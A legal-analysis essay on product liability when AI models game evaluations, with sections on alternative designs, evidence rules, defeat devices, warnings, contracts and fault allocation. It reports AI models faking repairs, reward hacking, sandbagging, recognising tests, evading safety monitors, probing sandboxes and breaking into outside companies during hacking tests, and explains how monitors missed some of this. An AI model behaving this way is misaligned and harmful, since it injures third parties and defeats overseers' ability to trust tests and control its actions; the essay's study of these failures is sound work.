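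*Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design*, by the drafters Henderson and Twerski, says the requirement to show a safer design applies to most design cases but not all. If a product fails to do what it is plainly meant to do, the paper treats the failure much like a manufacturing defect. An agent that only pretends to repair a program comes close to this exception. The developer would reply that the agent repairs most programs properly. The exception would not help Hugging Face, because agents built to find security flaws had found them.

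The claimant also has to specify what the developer should have changed. "A model that doesn't cheat" would be too vague. In the pending chatbot suits, plaintiffs name features such as hard refusals when a user asks about self-harm, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. For models that game their evaluations, the published evidence points to changes in both how developers train models and how they test them.

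### Cleaning up the training environments

Anthropic's month-long freeze in April 2026 is good evidence that a developer can clean up its training. By that spring, the company was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them. During the freeze, it flagged over 10% of its environments. It also rebuilt its review process, made every environment and its scoring meet a common specification, and put each repaired environment through a new check before using it again.

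A claimant could use this to show that cleaning the environments was feasible and to give the jury a rough idea of the cost. It is weaker evidence that the cleaning made models safer. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the flagged environments rewarded cheating and how many were simply broken, and it hasn't described training two otherwise identical models, one with the flagged environments and one without. Anthropic does say it thinks the spring's work is "a major reason" its released models are unlikely to seek rewards in more dangerous ways.

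Anthropic's experiment, which trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in 80 flawed environments, provides a controlled comparison. The resulting model attacked simulated outside systems and, to satisfy an automatic grader, gave advice on making biological weapons. It also repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat on a task.

Anthropic later put this model through a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. The researchers made the break-in easy, to test willingness rather than skill, and set a task no model could complete honestly. The model trained on flawed environments attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs (with an error range of about 26% to 52%), while eight of Anthropic's production models never did.

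This evidence shows what happens when a developer makes training much worse, but a design claim requires the claimant to show how much safer the actual model would have been if the developer had removed the bad environments from a mostly sound mix. The developer would point out that its production models scored zero in this simulation even though some flawed environments had slipped into their training. But those models include Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7, which broke into real companies, so a score of zero is weak evidence that a model is safe.

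### The version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic didn't choose

Claimants usually have to imagine an alternative design, but Anthropic built one for Claude Mythos 5. It trained two versions of the model, one of them using a few early environments meant to teach a model where to stop. In such an environment, the developer might make a task impossible and reward the model only for accepting failure. The other version was trained without these environments and was also penalised for asking unnecessary questions. Employees found this second version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it as Mythos 5.

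In September 2026, Anthropic called leaving the environments out "a mistake stemming from imperfect information" and said it probably contributed to Mythos 5 being unusually misaligned. A plaintiff's lawyer would tell the jury that the company had a safer model and chose the more convenient one.

The defence is that nobody knew this at the time. Anthropic's tests had shown only a small difference between the versions, within the normal variation between its training runs. It also had weak evidence that the extra environments made the model lazy, though it no longer believes they did. Most courts judge a design by what the maker could have known at the time of sale, so the later admission doesn't settle the matter.

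A follow-up experiment has the same limitation. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued training it on a broader set of these environments. It then scored both models for biased reasoning, and the new copy averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. But Anthropic has expanded the set since it trained Mythos 5, so the result shows what better training can do now, not how the rejected version would have behaved.

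### What the newer models show

Anthropic also simulated the conditions of the summer's incidents, using a hacking task whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets. In 82% of 150 runs, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting malicious code or breaking into a third party's system. The rate was 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

The gap is large enough to suggest that a safer design is possible. The newer models weren't weaker, since Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as the most capable it tested. In a related simulation of ordinary coding work, Mythos 5 tried to get past the limits of its sandbox in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. That result is more useful to a business customer than the hacking figures, because customers buy these models for this kind of work.

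The percentages are less reliable than the models' ranking. An AI system ran the simulation and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Whenever a model did serious harm, it had also correctly said that part of the situation was fake. Anthropic doesn't know how often the same conditions arise in real use.

A claimant suing over Mythos 5 would also face a timing problem, because later models don't prove that anyone could have built them earlier. Older models might be better evidence, since Opus 4.6 scored 21% in the hacking simulation and Opus 4.7 scored 22%, both far below Mythos 5. Anthropic would argue that these models are less capable, so customers who had to use them would lose some of what Mythos 5 offers. Opus 4.7 also attacked a real company despite its low score.

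### Inoculation prompting

Another training method was public well before the 2026 incidents. In inoculation prompting, the developer explicitly asks the model for the unwanted behaviour during training. For example, if a model might learn to cheat on programming tests, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) add an instruction to write the expected answers into the code so that the tests pass. The idea is that a model that cheats because it was told to is less likely to pick up cheating as a general habit, so it cheats less when it later works without the instruction. The method reduced unwanted behaviour in all four settings they tried, without much loss of the abilities they wanted the model to learn.

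On paper, this is close to an ideal alternative design. It requires little more than changing an instruction, and it leaves the product about as useful. Researchers described it in October 2025, with an example almost identical to what the boiler agent did. Anthropic already uses the technique when training Claude, as a backstop against cheating it fails to detect, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*.

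The evidence is incomplete because the four settings involved training on examples of bad behaviour, while most reward hacking comes from trial-and-error training. In separate experiments with trial-and-error training, inoculation cut wider misbehaviour, such as sabotage, by 75% to 90%, but the model still cheated on its training tasks more than 99% of the time. Inoculation may therefore do more to stop cheating from leading to attacks on outsiders than to stop the cheating itself. Anthropic's use of it did not prevent the 2026 incidents.

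The more obvious alternative is to forbid cheating during training, but an expert who proposed it could have difficulty defending it. As the title of The Decoder's article suggests, strict prohibitions can backfire, because a model that cheats anyway also learns to disobey. A jury may find it strange that the safer design is for the developer to tell its model that cheating is acceptable.

### Changing the test

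Hugging Face would not need to prove anything about training if a better-designed test would have kept the agents out of its systems. Changing a test is also usually cheaper than changing a model.

Removing impossible tasks is one of the best-supported design changes. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was so about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. OpenAI says the difficult tasks were a significant factor in leading its models to probe their sandbox.

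OpenAI could reply that tasks no model has solved aren't necessarily impossible. A test of a new model's limits needs tasks that older models failed, and dropping all 198 would remove the ones most likely to reveal a new ability. A better alternative is to confirm that each task has a solution before using it, as Anthropic now asks of the outside organisations that test its unreleased models. An expert could confirm this for a hacking task by completing it once. Checking all 898 tasks could cost a lot, but a tester could start with the ones that every model had failed.

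The longer OpenAI let its agents work on a task, the more likely they were to probe the sandbox and join the message board. OpenAI gave some of them far more working time than its customers can buy. A tester could set a lower time limit, but might then miss what a patient attacker could do with the model.

A model should also be able to give up. In Anthropic's incident from January 2026, the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target, which made the task impossible. Its command to abort failed because the test software was misconfigured, and it tried to give up seven more times. A working exit would have taken almost no effort to provide and has no obvious drawback.

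OpenAI reports that its models' tendency to compromise outside systems fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with production instructions and tooling instead of the lightweight instructions it uses to test research models. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary and says the tendency "can" drop that far, so the figure may be closer to the best case than the average.

Testers can also isolate the test from the internet, state clearly which systems are in scope and watch the run as it happens. The effect of stating the scope varies with the model. When Anthropic replayed the Opus 4.7 incident, the model kept engaging with the real company's systems in about 69% of cases. After researchers added a firm note that access was prohibited, it stopped every time. Mythos 5 was much harder to stop, so testers could not rely on instructions alone.

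### The objection that a capability test needs its safeguards off

Developers have a serious reason for removing safeguards. A hacking test is meant to show what a model could do for a criminal who got around its protections, and the developer uses the result to decide what protections the model needs. OpenAI says it runs ExploitGym without its usual filters for this purpose. Leaving the filters on would block the test. When Anthropic ran its own filters on the records of its incidents, the opening instructions were enough to trigger them, because those instructions described a hacking exercise.

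A claimant who argues that OpenAI should have left all its production safeguards on would probably lose. Leaving them all on would have made the evaluation useless, and the risk-utility test doesn't require an alternative design that does that.

But the objection applies only to safeguards that stop a model from attacking its assigned target. A model can still attack that target when it has been told to leave other systems alone, or when a monitor will end the run if it tries to reach them. ExploitGym was meant to measure whether a model could exploit a particular flaw, and a score doesn't measure that if the agent searched Hugging Face for the answer. Keeping the agent on its task would have made the score more accurate.

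OpenAI's hundredfold figure leaves this argument incomplete, because OpenAI tested the commercial instructions and tooling together and hasn't published whether models still solved as many tasks with them. If the instructions also made models give up early on hard problems, the test would understate what a criminal could get the models to do. A claimant would want an expert to compare how many tasks the models solve with and without the instructions and tooling, which OpenAI could easily do.

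A developer might also reasonably want to see what a model does with no restraints, but that makes the case for isolation stronger. OpenAI now says that such research needs strongly isolated environments. For tests that need an internet connection, the tester has to rely on monitoring.

The evidence on monitoring mostly favours claimants. OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch the conduct in its own incidents. A different monitor, which reviews records after the event, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 break-in because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the whole episode as a simulation. That monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when the reasoning was included, and about half when researchers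 removed it and left only the actions and their results. A claimant who proposes monitoring as the alternative would therefore have to say what the monitor should have looked at.

### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory is planning a series of hacking tests. Under its current plan, a model has a 5% chance of breaking out and causing $100 million of damage, so the expected loss is $5 million. For $2 million, the laboratory could isolate and monitor the tests properly, which would cut the chance to 0.5% and the expected loss to $500,000. The precaution saves $4.5 million in expected loss and costs $2 million, so the laboratory should take it.

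These figures are invented, and the parties would dispute each one. If the chance of a break-out without the precaution was only 2%, and the precaution still removed nine-tenths of that risk, the saving would be $1.8 million and the laboratory could reasonably decline to take the precaution. A laboratory that had already seen its agents take over an internal system would find it hard to defend the lower estimate.

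The cost of a precaution includes any usefulness lost. If isolation made the tests less informative, and the lost information was worth $3 million, the precaution would cost $5 million in total, more than the $4.5 million it would save. Most of the evidence of that value would come from the laboratory, which would have a reason to give a high figure. The laboratory might also invoke the economic loss rule and ask the court to leave much of the $100 million out of the calculation.

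The result can change again if a cheaper option exists. Suppose the laboratory could spend $100,000 to check that tasks are solvable, give models a working exit and state the scope clearly.

| Precaution | Cost | Chance of a $100 million loss | Expected loss | Cost plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 5% | $5 million | $5 million |
| Better tasks and instructions | $0.1 million | 1% | $1 million | $1.1 million |
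| Isolation and monitoring | $2 million | 0.5% | $0.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Both | $2.1 million | 0.4% | $0.4 million | $2.5 million |

On these numbers, a laboratory that had already improved its tasks and instructions could refuse to pay for isolation, because spending another $2 million would save only $600,000. A laboratory that had done nothing could not use that argument, because the claimant would point to the $100,000 option. Claimants therefore do best to propose the cheapest change that would have prevented their injury, even if a more expensive one would have been safer.

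### When a later fix can be used as evidence

Much of the best evidence about safer designs comes from what OpenAI and Anthropic changed after their incidents, but an American jury may never hear some of it. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant can't prove negligence, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning by pointing to a later measure that would have made the injury less likely (current wording in Counsel Stack's *Fed. R. Evid. 407*). The rule exists so that companies won't put off repairs for fear that a court will treat them as admissions of fault. Another reason for it is that a company may have improved something that was already reasonably safe.

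The rule doesn't cover measures the defendant took before the harmful event, even those it took after designing the product, according to a 1997 committee note in Justia's *Rule 407*. OpenAI closed some routes out of its network several days before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, so Hugging Face could use those changes as evidence. It probably couldn't use the monitoring that OpenAI introduced afterwards as evidence of carelessness. A tenant scalded in 2027 would be in a better position, because every fix from 2026 would have come before the injury. The tenant would still have to show that the fix was available when the developer sold the agent.

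The rule also has exceptions that let a judge admit a later fix to contradict a witness, or to prove that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes that. The drafters' example was *Boeing Airplane Co. v. Brown*, a suit over a B-52 bomber crash, according to *§ 13.08 Admissibility for Other Purposes*, a chapter on the rule.

If a developer's expert testifies that nobody can run a realistic hacking test with live monitoring, the claimant can tell the jury that the developer now runs one. The same could happen if the developer cites Wang and Huang to argue that nothing could have reduced the gaming. Its lawyers may prefer to concede that the precaution was possible and argue only that it wasn't worth the cost. Courts differ on whether that argument also counts as disputing feasibility.

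Some evidence may fall outside the rule. Many courts apply it to repairs but not to investigations, so Anthropic's simulations and OpenAI's hundredfold result might be admissible even though the companies produced them after the break-ins. Most federal courts also apply the rule only to the defendant's own measures, so a claimant suing OpenAI could point to what Anthropic changed, and vice versa.

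State courts have their own versions of the ban on using later fixes as evidence. North Dakota extended its ban to product liability claims, following the 1997 federal amendment, according to North Dakota Courts. In California, where most of the suits against OpenAI are pending, the state supreme court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the ban doesn't apply to strict product liability. Iowa's *Rule 5.407. Subsequent remedial measures* allows later fixes as evidence in strict liability claims over manufacturing defects. A tenant in Iowa could therefore show the jury how the developer later fixed the agent if the tenant claimed that the faked repair was a malfunction, but might not be able to if the claim was that the agent was carelessly designed.

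A claimant can use evidence only if the developer has kept it. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for states, would make developers keep test results and records of model behaviour for at least six years after release, and let a court draw conclusions against a developer that couldn't produce them. Courts would judge a model by the state of the art at the time, but meeting that standard would not be a complete defence. They would also consider whether a person could realistically have stopped the model in time, so monitors would help a developer little if nobody could act quickly on their alerts.

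### The best-supported alternative for each route to harm

When a model breaks out during a test, the strongest alternative designs are changes to the test. Isolation is the clearest alternative for the Anthropic incidents, since Anthropic accepts that it would have prevented them. OpenAI had tried isolation, so Hugging Face would do better to rely on live monitoring and a check that the tasks were solvable. OpenAI's own figures support both. A claim that OpenAI should have trained its prototype differently would be much harder to prove, because nobody has shown how that model would have behaved with cleaner training.

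For harm in use, the tenant has to find a safer design mainly in how the model was trained. OpenAI found that its reviewing program would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked, but that program looks for risky commands, and ten memorised answers in a boiler program don't look risky. The tenant's best options are training environments that reward a model for admitting failure, which Anthropic says can substantially reduce reward hacking, and inoculation prompting. Anthropic's records also suggest that developers can find a model's habit of gaming tests if they look for it. When Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for cases where the model made excuses for getting around a rule, the most common excuse, in 42% of the flagged cases, was that the tests wouldn't check.

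Evidence of a safer design is thinnest for a false pass, where the alternative is a better test and the claimant must show that it would have kept the model off the market. Anthropic has since added hacking tasks with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests, and Mythos 5 would have done badly on them. But when Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs with Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, it called this a potential cause for concern and did not announce that it would withdraw either model. A developer could cite this to argue that even an accurate result would not have stopped the release.

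## What a passed test is worth once models can game it

Suppose the developer of the boiler agent had tested it on 1,000 sample repairs before release and caught it faking none. The developer would offer that result as proof of care. The scalded tenant would answer that the agent behaved well only because it could tell a test from real work.

A passed test would help the developer least under the malfunction view and the EU directive, because both can hold a developer liable without carelessness. The directive does excuse defects that nobody could have discovered. In a negligence claim, a pass is useful evidence because testing is a large part of reasonable care, but the developer can still lose if it was careless in choosing the test or in trusting it.

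Gaming reduces the value of a pass, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose one new model in ten has a habit of faking repairs, the test catches 90% of the models with the habit, and models without it always pass. After a pass, the chance that a model has the habit falls from 10% to about 1%. If half the models with the habit recognise the test and behave well during it, the test catches only 45% of them, and a pass lowers the chance only to about 6%. If they all recognise it, the chance stays at 10%, so the developer learns nothing from the pass.

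Models can often recognise a test. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) cites an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model, scored 0.83 at telling tests from real use, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model can recognise a test without gaming it, but a developer that knows its model can recognise tests has a reason to check whether it games them.

### How well testers can detect sandbagging

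A tester who sees a low score can't easily tell a weak model from one that is deliberately underperforming. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, describes an experiment in which models had to do their best on multiplication questions, but also found a document saying the developer would remove their mathematical knowledge if they scored above 50%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 got 34% right, compared with 99% when the document said the knowledge would be removed for a low score instead. Nobody had told it to underperform, but the researchers had planted the document and given the model a long-term goal of advancing mathematics.

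*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI Security Institute study of detection in which two teams competed. The first team prepared five models and trained two of them, the sandbaggers, to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. To prove that it still had the ability, each sandbagger had to score at least ten percentage points higher on at least one test when given the password. The other three models were decoys, and the team could add distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives, to any of the five models. The second team had to find the sandbaggers without knowing how the first had trained the models.

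After up to 160 person-hours, the second team had classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and mistaking all three decoys for sandbaggers. Reading the test records didn't help, because the first team had trained its sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model. Measurements of the models' internal activity were more useful, but the distracting habits caused false alarms.

In a second round, the team had up to 80 more hours and could train the models. It found the sandbagger it had missed but still classified only two of the five models correctly. Training a sandbagger on a single correct answer from the test restored its full performance. However, this training sometimes improved the decoys too, so a better score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

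With this result, a plaintiff can point to a practical precaution. A developer doesn't need to know whether a model was sandbagging to choose its safeguards, but it does need to know what the model can do, and Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training to find out. A developer that released a model in 2027 because of a low hacking score would have to explain why it skipped this step.

It might have a good explanation. The AI Security Institute says the method may not work for open-ended tasks, where it is hard to demonstrate a perfect answer. It may also have been easier to get full performance from the study's sandbagging models than from a model that learned to sandbag by itself. The method requires access to the model's training, which outside testers often lack. So a pass from an independent tester could be weaker evidence that the model wasn't sandbagging than a pass from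 the developer, even though a jury might trust the independent tester more.

The study used few models and one detecting team, so its results don't establish a general detection rate. Newer research hasn't solved the problem. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to several models. Llama 3.3 70B, which the institute's team had used to build its sandbaggers, falsely confessed on three of them, and a smaller Llama model did so on six. Three other ordinary models made no false confessions. A confession obtained this way would be weak legal evidence.

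*Propensities Please* (2026) instead tests whether a model is willing to sandbag, because its true ability may be unknown. It presents ordinary data-analysis questions as part of a fictional danger test in which models that score high will lose some of their abilities. This can show that a model is prepared to sandbag, but a plaintiff would still have to prove that it did so on the test that led to its release.

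Retraining a model doesn't guarantee that its test results are reliable either. Gilbert + Tobin reports that OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, retrained OpenAI's o3 model and cut its covert rule-breaking from 13% to 0.4% in their test cases. But a model that has learned to hide its misbehavior can get the same test results as one that has stopped misbehaving.

### Anthropic's admission about its own tests

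A model can also pass because the test never covered the problem. Anthropic says its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" of misalignment as severe as the 2026 incidents revealed. The company doesn't claim that its models gamed those checks. It had never tested them on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of a simulation with signs of a real system.

There is some evidence that Mythos 5 also adjusted its answers to its audience. When researchers questioned it about the incident, it was more willing to admit possible harm if they told it no outside observer would see its answers. That makes its answers to an auditor less reliable, though it doesn't prove that the model deceived the auditors before its release.

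Anthropic now says that building tests that are representative of how a model behaves in use is an open research problem, so it would struggle to argue that a clean audit had settled how a model would behave. This admission came after the incidents, so it matters more for later models than for Mythos 5.

Knowing that a test is unreliable counts against a developer mainly if it acts as though the test were reliable, so it doesn't necessarily have to wait for perfect tests before releasing a model. Its doubts about the test help to show that it was careful if it keeps its filters on and monitors the model in use. But if it removes a safeguard because of a pass it had reason to distrust, the pass becomes part of the case against it.

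The developer might still say that it couldn't have foreseen how this particular model would game the test. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues against excusing developers merely because the harm came about in a novel or obscure way.

### The comparison with Volkswagen

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a product that behaved differently when tested. Their software detected laboratory emissions tests and adjusted the engine to pass, but the cars polluted much more on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference by measuring emissions on the road. The company admitted fitting the software to millions of cars, according to LBC's *Volkswagen loses EU court case in diesel emissions scandal* (2020).

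The legal term for this is a defeat device. EU law defines it as any element of a car's design that senses something such as temperature or speed in order to adjust the emission controls, and makes those controls less effective in conditions drivers can expect in normal use. The EU bans such devices, with narrow exceptions.

In 2020 the Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Arrêt dans l'affaire C-693/18*, held that software counts as a defeat device if it detects the approval test and improves the emission controls so that the car passes, even if the controls occasionally work equally well in ordinary driving. The court also held that a manufacturer can't justify the device by saying that it keeps the engine from ageing or clogging up.

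*Judgment of the Court in Case C-100/21* (2023) gave buyers a right to compensation from the manufacturer if the device caused them loss. Because the court read the rules as protecting individual buyers, a buyer in Germany could claim for ordinary negligence without proving intentional deception.

A third ruling, *CM and DS v Volkswagen AG* (2025), is the most useful for the tenant. The court held that official approval of a car does not release its manufacturer from paying compensation. The authority may have approved the car without knowing about the device. If approval were a defence, the manufacturer could also defeat every claim over a car that matched the approved type, even if everyone agreed that the device was illegal. A court could reason the same way about a developer that relies on a gamed safety test, although the ruling is about car legislation, not AI.

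The comparison is weaker on intention, because Volkswagen's engineers meant to deceive the laboratory, while a model may learn to behave better when tested without anyone wanting it to. *An Introduction to AI Sandbagging*, a forum post that also discusses Volkswagen, distinguishes sandbagging by a developer from sandbagging by the model.

This difference could decide a case in England. In July 2026, in the *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation*, the High Court rejected most of the main allegations brought by about 1.6 million claimants. It held that a defeat device must be intended to make the emission controls work differently when they sense a test. Showing that the controls worked less well outside test conditions was not enough by itself.

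The judge also said that the device must "objectively" operate with that purpose, according to Clifford Chance's *"Dieselgate" Group Litigation* (2026). A tenant might argue that a model's purpose can be judged from its behaviour, whatever its developer wanted. But that would be difficult to argue because the court insisted on intention, and the ruling may change on appeal.

The EU cases are a closer comparison for the tenant. Some of them concern a "temperature window", software that weakens the emission controls in cold weather without checking whether the car is being tested. A coding agent that behaves honestly on short test repairs but fakes long ones would be similar. Its good results would be misleading even if it had never recognised a test.

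Ferrara defines an AI defeat device by behaviour, which avoids the problem of intention. The model must respond to something that distinguishes tests from real use, change its behaviour without disclosing this, and do better on the test as a result. He leaves open who is to blame if nobody installed the device. Intention would matter mainly if the tenant alleged fraud, which requires proof that the developer knew its statements were false or didn't care whether they were true. If the developer discovered that the model behaved differently in tests and kept advertising the old result, its position would be much closer to Volkswagen's.

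### What a developer should tell deployers

Even if the agent's design were acceptable, the tenant could claim that it came without a reasonable warning. In most American states, the tenant would have to show that the developer knew or should have known of the danger, that a reasonable warning would have reduced it, and that the lack of one contributed to the injury. Evidence of gaming in the developer's training records would strongly support the first point.

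The developer would normally give the warning to the boiler company, since it can't reach the tenant. A notice that the agent "may make mistakes" would probably be too vague, because it would prompt a programmer to look for bugs but not for memorised answers. A useful warning would state that the agent sometimes passes tests without fixing the fault, and that customers should check its work on inputs it hasn't seen.

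The developer should also explain how far its own test results apply to the product it sells:

- how often the model gamed tasks during training and testing, and in what way
- whether the tested version had the same instructions, safeguards and time limits as the one on sale
- whether the developer checked for sandbagging, and how
- whether further training by the customer could weaken the model's safeguards

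The last point matters because, according to Gilbert + Tobin, the training that reduced o3's covert rule-breaking became much less effective after later training. A boiler company that trained the agent on the company's code could unknowingly undo some of the developer's work.

Even a good warning might not have prevented the scald. The developer would argue that the boiler company would have ignored it, although some states presume that people heed an adequate warning. A warning also doesn't always excuse a dangerous design, particularly if the developer could have made the design safer at little cost.

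The duty may continue after the sale. Many American courts require a manufacturer to warn customers about a serious danger it discovers later, if it can identify and reach them. A developer that provides its model over the internet can easily do both. If it learned in March that the agent fakes repairs and still hadn't warned customers when the tenant was scalded in June, its failure to warn would be hard to defend.

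### When a published score becomes misleading

The statement "our agent faked none of 1,000 test repairs" could be true and still mislead customers. Under American consumer protection law, whether a claim is deceptive generally depends on the overall impression it gives a reasonable customer, including through what the seller left out. A regulator usually doesn't have to prove that the seller meant to deceive.

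A score would be misleading if the developer had specific evidence that the result was unreliable and kept quiet about it. For example, the agent's written reasoning might show that it had recognised the test in half the runs. The fact that some models can game tests wouldn't be enough on its own. The wording matters too, because "it doesn't fake repairs" is a promise about real use, and a result such as "it faked none of our test repairs" may not support it.

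A developer can also mislead customers about which model it tested. In April 2025, Meta submitted an "experimental" version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to LMArena, a public ranking, where it briefly came second. Meta released a different version to the public. LMArena said Meta had not interpreted its rules as LMArena expected, and it changed the rules. Whatever Meta intended, a customer who chose the released model because of that ranking would have relied on the performance of another model.

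Ferrara recommends that published scores include a check of whether a model's behaviour changes with cues such as question format or signs of monitoring. This would make a score more informative, but a developer that published poor results would also give plaintiffs evidence that it knew of the problem. Omitting poor results would be riskier, since a court could order the developer to produce them and the omission might look deliberate.

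A misleading score could also help a business recover purely financial losses, because the economic loss rule has an exception for some information that a defendant invites others to rely on. A firm that bought a payroll agent because of its published reliability score could try to use this exception, unless its contract said that it had not relied on such figures. The scalded tenant never saw the score, so the tenant could better use it as evidence of what the developer knew.

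### Allocating the loss by contract

A deployer doesn't have to leave all this to the courts. In an article in the *Harvard Journal of Law and Technology*, the American lawyers Irvin, Pryor, Chang and Wiley propose that developers and their customers deal with sandbagging through warranties and indemnities. A warranty is a contractual promise that something is true, and an indemnity is a promise to cover a particular loss. As Gilbert + Tobin summarises the proposal, the developer would warrant that it:

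- has done nothing in development that "induces, enables or permits" sandbagging
- has not become aware, through its own testing or reports from others, that the model has sandbagged or is capable of it
- has not deployed a model that sandbags
- has reasonable safeguards to detect, investigate and correct sandbagging

The second promise depends on what the developer knows, which on its own would reward a developer for not looking. The fourth corrects this by requiring reasonable efforts to look. The third is much stricter, because a developer could break it without knowing or being careless. It is an exception to the overall approach, which Gilbert + Tobin describes as a move away from strict liability.

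Reed Smith suggests similar terms for companies that buy AI businesses. The seller would promise that its models contain no mechanism, deliberate or "emergent", that is likely to detect tests and change behaviour in ways that undermine them. The seller would also disclose known reward hacking, and the buyer could test the models itself before completing the purchase. If a hidden trigger caused a model to behave materially differently in use than it had in tests, the seller would cover the losses.

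One objection is that a seller can't warrant that a model is free of sandbagging if it has no way to detect it. Gilbert + Tobin goes further, arguing that every advanced model is "capable of engaging" in sandbagging, so no developer could truthfully make some of these warranties.

Irvin and colleagues reply that warranties also determine who pays for a risk that neither side fully understands. The seller of a company may promise that the company has no unknown tax debts, even though the seller can't be certain. The buyer is paying for the seller to bear the loss if the promise turns out to be wrong.

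That answers the objection in principle, but the contract needs careful wording. A developer that has read the sandbagging research could agree to pay if its model turns out to have hidden an ability, but it shouldn't state as a fact that the model can't sandbag. The parties would also need a way to tell whether the model had hidden an ability, since even specialists wrongly accused harmless models in the institute's study. They could avoid arguing about the model's motives by using a measurable gap. For instance, the developer might pay if the model performed at least ten percentage points better or worse in use than in an agreed test, and the difference caused the loss.

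Pricing the warranty is harder because every customer uses the same weights. Suppose there is a 1 in 200 chance that a model has a hidden fault that would cost each customer $1 million. The expected loss is $5,000 per customer, so a developer with 400 customers might charge them $2 million altogether for the warranty. But if the fault exists, the developer could owe all 400 customers at once, or $400 million. It would probably insist on capping its liability, leaving customers to insure themselves against the rest.

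A deployer's knowledge could also weaken its claim. Some American courts are reluctant to enforce a warranty if the buyer knew it was untrue when signing the contract. Dealmakers call this kind of claim "sandbagging," a different sense of the word from the one used about AI models. A deployer that knows about the research should have the contract say that its knowledge doesn't affect its right to payment.

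None of these terms would bind the tenant, who signed nothing. The tenant could still sue the developer or the boiler company. The warranty would matter only if the boiler company paid the tenant and then wanted the developer to reimburse it.

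## How the loss divides among developer, evaluator and deployer

When a model breaks out of a test or fakes a repair, more than one party has often been careless. The developer trained the model, the evaluator may have left a connection open, the deployer may have skipped a check, and the victim may have used weak passwords. A court has to decide how much of the loss each of them bears, and who bears the share of any party that cannot pay.

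### Dividing a $10 million loss

Almost every American state uses comparative fault, in which the jury assigns each party a percentage of the blame and the victim's compensation falls by the victim's own percentage. In many states, a victim who was mostly to blame gets nothing. A few states, including Maryland and Virginia, keep an older rule under which a victim who was at all careless usually loses a negligence claim.

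Suppose a model escapes during a test and causes $10 million in legally compensable damage. The jury assigns 60% of the fault to the developer, 30% to the evaluator and 10% to the victim. The victim can recover up to $9 million, of which the developer's share is $6 million and the evaluator's is $3 million.

If the evaluator is a small firm that can pay only $0.5 million, the result depends on state law. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the victim gets $6.5 million and bears the missing $2.5 million. Under joint and several liability, either defendant can be held liable for the full $9 million, so the developer pays the $8.5 million that the evaluator can't. Some states divide the missing $2.5 million between the developer and the victim in proportion to their fault. The ratio here is six to one, so the developer pays another $2.14 million and the victim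 absorbs $0.36 million.

| Rule | Developer pays | Evaluator pays | Victim receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $6 million | $0.5 million | $6.5 million |
| Joint and several liability | $8.5 million | $0.5 million | $9 million |
| Joint and several, with the shortfall spread | $8.14 million | $0.5 million | $8.64 million |

A defendant that pays more than its share can usually claim the excess from the others, a right called contribution. The developer that paid $8.5 million would have a contribution claim for $2.5 million against a firm with no assets left. Indemnity shifts the whole loss to another party. It usually comes from a contract, for example if the evaluator promised to cover any damage its test environment caused. The law sometimes also grants it to a party that did nothing wrong, such as a shop that had to compensate a customer for a defective kettle.

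In California, where most of the suits against OpenAI are pending, a defendant's liability for negligence depends on the type of harm. Defendants are jointly and severally liable for costs such as medical bills and repairs, so any one of them can be made to pay the full amount, but each owes only its own share of the compensation for pain and suffering. If a model wrecked a company's servers, the company could therefore collect its whole repair bill from the richest defendant.

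### When the test itself does the damage

Like anyone whose work could injure a stranger, an evaluator that sets up a hacking exercise must take reasonable care to keep the exercise from reaching outsiders. Claude's break-ins during tests in Irregular's environments raise the question of how to divide the blame when two companies each had a chance to prevent the harm. No lawsuit over the break-ins is publicly known. Neither Irregular nor the developers involved answered a reporter's question about whether any victims were considering legal action, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.

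Anthropic would have a good case for putting most of the blame on Irregular, a specialist that built the environments and chose the name of the fictional target. Irregular left internet access on unintentionally, according to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*. It normally checks that a made-up name doesn't belong to a real company or website, but it missed this one through "human oversight". The same evaluation went wrong for more than one of its customers, which suggests the fault lay more in the environment than in how any one developer used it.

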